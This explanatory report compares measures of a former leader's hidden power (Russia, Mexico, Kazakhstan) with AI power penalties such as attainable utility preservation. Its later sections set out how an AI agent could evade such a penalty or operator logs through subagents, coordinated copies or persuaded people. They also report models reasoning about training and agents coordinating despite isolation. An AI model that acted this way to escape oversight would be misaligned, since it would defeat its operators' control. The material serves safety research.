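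Patrons also complicate the measurement. If Putin gives an ally a powerful ministry, the ally's score rises, and the model attributes the increase to the ministry rather than to Putin. Baturo and Elkink tried to account for this by identifying each politician's patrons from press reports and biographies and adding the patrons' own scores to the model. This barely changed the ratio. But they concede that informal networks may decide who gets which post, in which case the estimated office effect is too large. That matters a great deal for this report because most patrons try to keep control through appointments.

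The survey covers only the top 100, which probably biases the results in the other direction. People who lose their posts and all their influence tend to drop off the list, so the remaining scores after a demotion come from people who kept some influence. This would make losing a post look less damaging than it is.

Despite these problems, the result is strong evidence that titles in such regimes are not empty. In every version of the model, office mattered at least as much as the person, even in Russia, where one might expect titles to mean little. This is consistent with Putin's dominance of Medvedev. Most of the people in the survey had influence because of their posts, so a patron who could decide who got those posts had power over nearly all of them. Cárdenas had the same advantage over Calles in 1935.

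The Ukrainian check offers some reassurance, but it uses a magazine's annual ranking, with only 717 usable observations, and the two countries have similar institutions. The ratio may not hold in Argentina or Kazakhstan.

### Reading governors' speeches

Officials have much stronger reasons than outside experts to work out who is in charge, because their careers depend on it. González Morfín used this idea informally when he studied whom Mexican officials wrote to under Calles. Baturo and Mikhaylov did something similar for the tandem with the annual addresses that Russian governors gave to their regional parliaments. The governors did not know whether Putin or Medvedev would decide whether to reappoint them after 2012.

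The method works only if the two leaders talk differently, as Medvedev and Putin did. In his 2009 address to parliament, Medvedev used "modernisation" 20 times and "democracy" eight times, while Putin used neither word in his. Both men mentioned stability and energy about equally often.

Baturo and Mikhaylov then used a technique called Wordscores, which places texts on a line between two others:

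1. They gave Medvedev's address a score of −1 and Putin's a score of +1.
2. Each word gets a score according to how often each leader used it, allowing for the length of the speeches. A word that only Medvedev used scores −1, and one that both used equally scores 0. If Putin used a word three times as often as Medvedev, it scores +0.5, because three quarters of its use is Putin's and one quarter is Medvedev's.
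3. A governor's address gets the average score of the words in it, counting each word as often as it appears. Words that neither leader used do not count, so the names of local towns and factories have no effect.

They collected 233 addresses from November 2008 to August 2012, nearly all that existed, and grouped them into four periods. Each period began with the president's annual address, so that governors always spoke after him. They left out the leaders' passages on foreign affairs, which governors rarely discuss.

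In 2009 the average governor was close to the midpoint between Medvedev and Putin. The average stayed fairly stable in 2010, with some signs of a slight move towards Medvedev, but moved clearly towards Putin in 2011 and further in 2012. The 2011 period ends on 24 September, the day Putin and Medvedev announced the swap, so the governors had begun moving towards Putin before the public was told who would run. Their move is more striking because Medvedev had replaced or reappointed many of them by then.

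Several other things could have contributed to the shift. The speeches that define −1 and +1 changed from year to year, so a governor who repeated the same text could have moved along the scale. Medvedev had also signed a law requiring governors to report to their parliaments every year from March 2010. Some governors who had previously avoided these speeches then had to give them, and they may have differed from the others. Governors also had to deliver votes for United Russia in December 2011, which gave them reason to repeat the words of its chairman, Putin, regardless of who was going to be president.

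Baturo and Mikhaylov checked their results against the same monthly expert survey used for the office-and-person model. Before the announcement, the experts gave Putin an average score of 9.42 and Medvedev 9.15. Medvedev was ahead only twice, in September 2009 and June 2010, both times after prominent speeches. The gap widened sharply in May 2011, when Medvedev held a press conference without declaring his candidacy, and again in September.

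The two sources agree on the trend, but the experts and the governors were following the same news, so they could have shared the same mistakes. The average gap of 0.28 points is also hard to believe. It suggests that Putin and Medvedev were near equals, yet Medvedev had almost nothing to bargain with when the presidency was at stake. The scale stops at 10, which leaves little room to separate two people near the top. The experts may also have been rating day-to-day influence over policy, which Medvedev did share.

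The speech method works only when the patron and the successor say different things. A perfectly obedient proxy would repeat the patron's themes, so researchers could not tell from the governors' words whom they were following. Lurleen Wallace, for example, continued her husband's policy on segregation, so counting words in Alabama would not have shown which of them was in charge.

### Indices of personal rule

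Other researchers measure how far a whole government depends on one person. The best-known index, by political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, uses a statistical model to turn answers to yes-or-no questions about dictatorships since 1946 into a single score for each year. The questions include whether the leader personally controls the security services and promotes their officers for loyalty, whether the leader chooses the ruling party's top committee, and whether people need the leader's favour to get high office.

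Such an index covers many of the means of control that patrons try to keep, but it can't by itself identify who holds power. Each question is about "the leader," and someone has to decide who that is before answering. For Russia in 2010, the answer to whether the leader had chosen the heads of the security services depends on whether the leader was Putin or Medvedev.

A high score also doesn't mean that someone other than the officeholder holds power. A Mexican president after 1940 and a patron behind a proxy could get similar scores, even though the term limit ended only the president's power.

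In their introduction to a special issue of *Democratization*, Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) treat personalisation as a gradual process in which authority becomes concentrated in one executive, and they argue against sorting governments into personalist and non-personalist ones. The process can happen in democracies as well as dictatorships, and it can stop before it reaches personal rule. On this view, researchers should look at how a leader weakens checks and collective decision-making from year to year.

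A yearly measure suits the problem of term limits better because it could pick up a patron's preparations, which usually begin well before he leaves office. Nazarbayev gave himself the lifelong right to chair the Security Council eight months before he resigned, and Calles began organising his party in his last months as president. But a measure that covers only the executive in office will exclude the patron from the day of the handover, when power is most likely to separate from the post.

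### What would happen if a limit depended on a measure

No country appears to use any of these measures to enforce a term limit. A law could do so, for example by barring a former president from politics if a panel of experts judged that he or she was still the effective leader. This would avoid the weakness of limits that count only years in office, but it would also give every patron a reason to lower the score.

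Some of the measures would be very easy to defeat. Governors could quote the president in speeches while taking orders from the patron by telephone. The office-and-person model works only if people change posts, so a patron could hide personal power by keeping everyone in the same job. Fifty experts are also open to pressure, particularly if they work for government-controlled media. The Russian survey may have been informative partly because its results had few consequences.

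Sandra Torres's divorce shows how quickly people adjust to a legal test. The Guatemalan judges could at least see that the couple had divorced and ask why. If the test had been whether she was likely to obey Colom, the two could have staged a public quarrel, and courts would have had difficulty telling it from a real one.

Timing is another difficulty, because a court that has to approve candidates needs an answer within weeks. The office-and-person model gives one only after people have moved between posts, and historians often take decades. By the time there is good evidence about a patron, he has usually returned to office or lost to his successor.

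The test would also flag people who had done nothing wrong. Charles de Gaulle held no office for most of France's Fourth Republic (1946–1958), but Baturo and Elkink point out that none of its nearly two dozen prime ministers could match his personal influence. That influence came from his party, his wartime network and his reputation. A former president with similar standing would score highly without giving any orders. Penalising people for high scores would then punish popularity, and the government would be tempted to use the penalty against its strongest critic.

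A reasonable counterargument is that hiding power can reduce it. If officials obey whoever they expect others to obey, as Hale argues, they need to see the patron being obeyed. Calles let Congress and the newspapers see that he could bring down a party leader. Fewer people might obey a patron who gives orders secretly to fool a measure, especially where officials have no private way to learn what others believe. The patron would lose much less power in a small inner circle like the one around Putin, whose members had known him for years.

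A law can avoid most of these problems by restricting which posts former leaders may hold instead of trying to measure their influence. Anyone can check whether a former president chairs the ruling party or sits on a security council, and Dixon and Landau's proposal to bar former presidents from important posts for a time relies on this. If office gives most politicians more influence than their personal qualities do, such a ban should remove much of a typical patron's remaining influence. It would do less against a leader like Deng Xiaoping, who kept much of his power without any post.

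## How an AI system under a power cap could hold power through others

Some AI researchers have proposed a power penalty, a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its reward as its own power, by some formal measure, grows. The penalty applies to de facto power, whether or not the system holds any office, whereas no country enforces a term limit by measuring a former leader's power. One of the main objections is that the system could do something similar to what Calles did in Mexico, keeping its own measured power low while another system holds the power.

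The evidence comes from mathematical arguments and experiments in small simulated worlds. No major developer appears to use a power penalty in a deployed system, so there is no record of evasion in practice.

### Why penalise power

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Its designers write the rule that gives the reward, and they can easily get it wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of such a mistake. Correcting the rule afterwards does not repair the equipment. The robot may also have a reason to avoid correction, since it can't earn reward while it is switched off.

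*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a formal version of this argument. An agent can enter one of two rooms or shut itself down, which leaves it in a single state for good. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two positions or move between them. The left-hand room is similar, except that the agent can't stay in one of the positions. If power means the ability to achieve a range of possible goals, the right-hand room gives the most power and shutdown the least, and only an unusual reward rule would make shutdown the best choice. The result is about agents that choose optimally, so it doesn't prove that any particular trained system will seek power, but it gives designers a reason to discourage power-seeking.

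A 2016 proposal would have penalised "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions control what it later observes. Turner and colleagues object that this measure depends too much on how the programmers encode the actions.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues instead propose attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. The agent's designers choose these goals and may generate them at random. AUP penalizes the agent for any action that changes its ability to pursue them, compared with doing nothing. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that gains them will usually change its ability to pursue many auxiliary goals at once.

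With n auxiliary goals, the formulas are:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

- s is the current state of the world, and a is the action the agent is considering.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing for one step.
- R(s, a) is the reward for the agent's main task.
- Q₁(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on the first auxiliary goal if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Qₙ is the same for the last auxiliary goal.
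- The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whether it is a gain or a loss.
- Scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which must be positive for this version to work.
- λ (lambda) is a weight, zero or more, that sets how much the penalty matters.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, worth 4 and 6 to it if it does nothing. An action that earns 1 on the main task would change these values to 5 and 3. The penalty is 1 + 3 = 4, which is divided by the scale of 10 to give 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.27, and keeps a reward of about 0.73.

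At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step. Turner and colleagues considered comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted, but this gives the agent an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt would have a reason to put the vase back afterwards, so that it breaks as it would have without the robot.

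These penalties count gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators gains ability, because it can pursue nearly every goal better than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

AUP penalizes changes in ability but does not forbid them, so it isn't strictly a cap. The agent will still gain power if the extra reward is large enough. The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. In most of the tests, finishing the task ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. The agent then earned 1 − λ for finishing, so it never finished when λ was above 1. When λ was too low, the side effects came back. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

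### What the tests covered

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The researchers used thirty random auxiliary goals by default, though as few as five were enough to prevent a side effect. A version of the agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid got the best outcome in all five grids.

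A version that learned without such a model disabled its off-switch, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996 and one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 per step for staying on, disabling the switch is worth 250 and waiting a step is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, 1. It should have been 250, because the system would have been shut down if it had left the switch alone.

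Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the tests to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes according to simple rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets λ by adjusting it while the system is in use, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. It also replaces the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses.

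None of the five original grids contained a helper that the agent could build or direct.

### The subagent objection

In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that an agent could get around AUP by using a subagent, which is another system or process that it creates or directs to act on its behalf. The Q-values describe what one particular agent could achieve. If that agent builds a subagent with the same main goal, the subagent can gain resources and abilities while the first agent's own prospects on the auxiliary goals, and therefore its penalty, stay the same.

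The step-by-step comparison makes this easier. Once the helper exists, the first agent can do nothing, and its penalty is zero because its action is compared with doing nothing. It is penalized only for changes in its own abilities while it builds the helper, and Armstrong gave toy examples with no such changes. *Appendix*, a technical note on how a subagent could get powerful, adds that such a subagent has many ways to keep the first agent's expected rewards steady.

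A larger λ doesn't help here, because it multiplies a penalty of zero. The adjustable λ in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has the same limitation unless the designers choose a scoring function that includes what helpers can do.

Armstrong also noted a limit to his objection. If the first agent could order the helper to do anything, it could pursue an auxiliary goal by giving the helper an order. Accurate Q-values would include that option, so a fully obedient helper would raise the penalty. The agent avoids this increase if the helper works on the main goal but won't take orders on the auxiliary ones.

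An agent therefore has to give up some control over its helper to get around AUP. A patron at a term limit also gives up control, usually unwillingly, and often regrets it. The agent loses less if the helper shares its main goal. The closest human parallel is probably a managed succession to someone like-minded, rather than a puppet president.

Armstrong thought that comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted would keep some restrictions on a helper, but mostly not those that limit gains in power. This comparison also brings back the vase problem.

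### Changing what the penalty measures

Turner replied within days, proposing to drop the auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its main goal. An agent seeks power mainly because power helps it achieve that goal. The change also closes the loophole left by random auxiliary goals, because the agent can't become better able to achieve its main goal without being penalised.

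The new version doesn't close the loophole created by doing nothing. Armstrong answered that an agent could still arrange for a helper to keep both sides of the comparison equal while it was being built, and then stop acting. Turner largely agreed, and both saw the helper as one example of how an agent can lower its measured ability by restricting its own future actions. But Turner thought someone might fix this design flaw, because researchers had fixed earlier flaws that critics thought fatal. That hope is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's objection. Other researchers complained that the new version had been tested very little and lacked AUP's protection against side effects, which had been one of AUP's main attractions.

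Another possible change is to penalise any increase in anyone's ability to achieve the agent's goal. This would cover gains by the helper, but also gains by people, so an agent that makes medicines would have a reason to stop a human chemist from learning to make them.

To avoid this, the designers need a rule for what counts as a helper. Armstrong doubted that they could write one. A helper does not have to be intelligent, since an agent could use a boulder by setting it rolling in the right direction. A boulder cannot choose, so it makes little sense to ask how well it could pursue some other goal.

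### A worked example

Suppose the designers can identify the helper and quantify its power. In this invented example, an agent has power 10 under a cap of 10, and it directs a helper with power 40. A measure that counts only what the agent can do by itself gives 10, so the agent appears to comply.

The designers could instead count the helper's power in proportion to the chance that it will obey:

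total power = agent's own power + probability of obeying × helper's power

| Probability that the helper obeys | Calculation | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| Helper not counted | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 + 36 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 10 + 12 | 22 |

A probability of 0.3 is closer to what a patron might expect from a disloyal human successor. The total exceeds the cap in both cases, as it would for any helper with some chance of obeying, because the agent has already used its whole allowance. A cap that counts helpers must be higher than one that doesn't, or the agent must give up some of its own power before it delegates.

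Under the formula, the agent also benefits from having a helper that seems disobedient. Suppose the agent gives half of its power to a helper that had none. If the helper obeys with probability 0.9, the total falls from 10 to 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. If the probability is 0.3, the total falls to 6.5, which leaves the agent room to gain another 3.5. An agent would benefit most from a helper that looked unreliable but actually obeyed, just as Sandra Torres would have benefited in Guatemala if the courts had accepted her divorce as genuine.

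The probability that a helper will obey is hard to estimate because it depends on the order. A helper may follow every routine instruction and still refuse an important one. Tokayev, for example, deferred to Nazarbayev in his first years as Kazakhstan's president, but in January 2022 he took over Nazarbayev's post as chairman of the Security Council.

Testing gives only a rough estimate of how often a helper obeys. A helper that obeys 86 percent of the time will still follow every order in about 5 percent of twenty-order tests. The estimate is even less reliable if the orders don't resemble the ones that would matter in practice, or if the helper can tell that it is being tested. New training or new instructions could also change how often the helper obeys after the test.

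Armstrong's objection also suggests that the formula should weight a helper's power by the probability that its actions serve the agent's goal, rather than the probability that it obeys. A helper that shares the agent's goal but takes no orders has zero probability of obeying, so the formula would give a total of 10 even though a system with power 40 was working towards the same goal. To estimate whether the helper's actions serve that goal, the designers would need to know what both systems are trying to achieve. If they could reliably find that out, they would have much less need for a power penalty.

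### Measuring people's power instead

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should try to increase the combined power of people. If a helper took power from people, the system's score would fall no matter who had built the helper or whether it took orders. This is a clear advantage over AUP because nobody would have to decide which machines count as subagents.

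But this objective doesn't cap the system's own power. The paper reports a gridworld test and analyses some standard situations, and it concedes that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse a pause, and widen the gap in power between AI systems and individual humans. It argues that these effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's combined power. This argument isn't very convincing for pauses, because the system would be relying on its own estimate of people's power, and operators most need to pause it when that estimate is wrong.

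One useful idea in the paper is for designers to make the system assume a small risk that it will start acting at random or reducing people's power. The system would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

The method still can't handle environments too large for an exact calculation of human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) leaves the algorithms for estimating that power to a later paper, and calls for thorough, independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

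### Requiring helpers to accept correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The paper requires, among other things, that any subagents or successors the system creates also obey shutdown commands. It does not limit how powerful they may be. A comparable rule for presidents would let a president install any successor, as long as voters or courts could remove both of them.

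Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, were already sceptical of penalties in 2015. They argued that an agent penalised for building helpers without an off-switch would still have the same incentive to build one, and would look for something just outside the definition. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. The objection applies well to AUP, because Armstrong's helper is very close to what they predicted. But at the time they had no design that met all their requirements.

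Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a method that rewards each action by what it would be expected to achieve if the agent could refuse any correction without penalty, then adds a small bonus for accepting corrections. Suppose a task is worth 10, disabling the off-switch reduces the reward by 1, and the bonus is 0.1. An agent that does the task gets 10.1 if it accepts correction, 10 if it refuses, and at most 9.1 if it disables the switch. Sabotage gains the agent nothing because the calculation already assumes it can refuse without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting correction better than refusing.

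Hudson extends this to helpers and successors. A corrigible agent might otherwise build a helper that resists correction, either because doing so takes fewer resources or because people could later change a corrigible helper's goal. In the extended version, the agent can refuse corrections to itself and all its descendants, and it gets the bonus for accepting those corrections. It also gets a penalty for creating a system that doesn't follow the same rule.

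This gives the first agent a veto over corrections to every system descended from it, and only the bonus discourages it from using that veto. Hudson proves that the design works in a simplified model with a known list of the actions that create incorrigible helpers. In practice somebody would have to write that list, and Hudson says this needs more research on where one agent ends and another begins. Armstrong raised much the same difficulty with the boulder. Hudson's two gridworld experiments gave good results on accepting shutdown and accepting a new goal, but neither involved helpers.

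*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, February 2026) combines corrigibility with a form of AUP. The system has five goals, in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes and, only then, do its task. The fourth goal comes from AUP. Any agent the system creates must inherit the same five goals.

Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the system will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step, if it learns its goals and plans its actions with only small errors. The guarantee weakens quickly over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 170 times higher over 100 rounds than over one, and about 15,000 times higher over 500 rounds. Unless the errors are tiny, the limit soon exceeds 100 percent and no longer guarantees anything.

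The proof also assumes the inheritance rule, which covers agents that the system creates through a designated command but would not obviously cover a person whom the system persuades to help. Nayebi shows that if an attacker alters one of the descendants, no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, and checking a fixed number of steps remains feasible. Nayebi says that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" (large language models).

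In 2015, nobody had a design that met the requirements, even in theory. Hudson and Nayebi have made progress since then, but their proofs still depend on someone being able to recognise when the agent creates a helper.

### How AI helpers differ from human proxies

A human proxy may turn on a patron because he would rather rule than obey. Two copies of one AI model may not have that motive. If both want the same outcome and neither cares which of them brings it about, neither gains by taking power from the other. The first copy would then not need compromising files or a legal right to return to keep the second loyal.

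Copies may also all obey or all refuse the same order. Suppose an agent relies on ten helpers, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, as ten officials might, all ten will obey about 35 percent of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all ten will obey 90 percent of the time. The weighted formula gives the same total in both cases, so it understates the danger from copies when the plan needs every one of them.

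But copies don't necessarily share goals. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions and on what it has read during a task, so two copies with different jobs may act quite differently. Even copies with the same goal can be rivals. If each aims to keep itself running, they may compete for the same computers, much as two politicians may compete for the presidency. And an agent that trains a new model as its helper faces a principal–agent problem, because it has to get the new model to share its goals, which human developers haven't fully worked out how to do either.

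Recent evidence on this is only indirect. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions in training will shape future models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated although they were meant to be isolated. Neither paper reports testing a power penalty, so they don't show whether a system under one would look for helpers.

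An AI system is in one important way easier to watch than a patron, whose private conversations usually leave no record. An operator can log the messages the system sends and the permissions each process holds, such as which accounts and machines it may use. Permissions are also a bit like political offices, since an operator can check which process holds them without estimating its influence. A rule that no helper may have permissions its creator lacks would work much like a ban on former presidents leading the ruling party.

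Logs are limited too, because they cover only the computers that the operator controls and somebody has to understand them. Copies of the system that reason in the same way might also act together without exchanging messages, in which case the logs would contain no orders.

An AI system could also hold power through people, such as an official who relies on its advice or a contractor who carries out its requests. These people can refuse or go to the police, so human disloyalty is again a safeguard. But an operator can't log a person's thoughts or revoke their loyalties, and penalizing the system for influencing people would discourage it from giving good advice.

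Working out how much of such a person's power to count toward the AI system's cap would also be difficult. If a mayor follows the system's advice on 90 of 100 decisions but would have made the same choice without it on 70 of those 90, the system changed only 20 decisions. Someone has to guess what the mayor would have done alone to get that figure, and it doesn't show whether the 20 decisions were about road repairs or about who should run the police.
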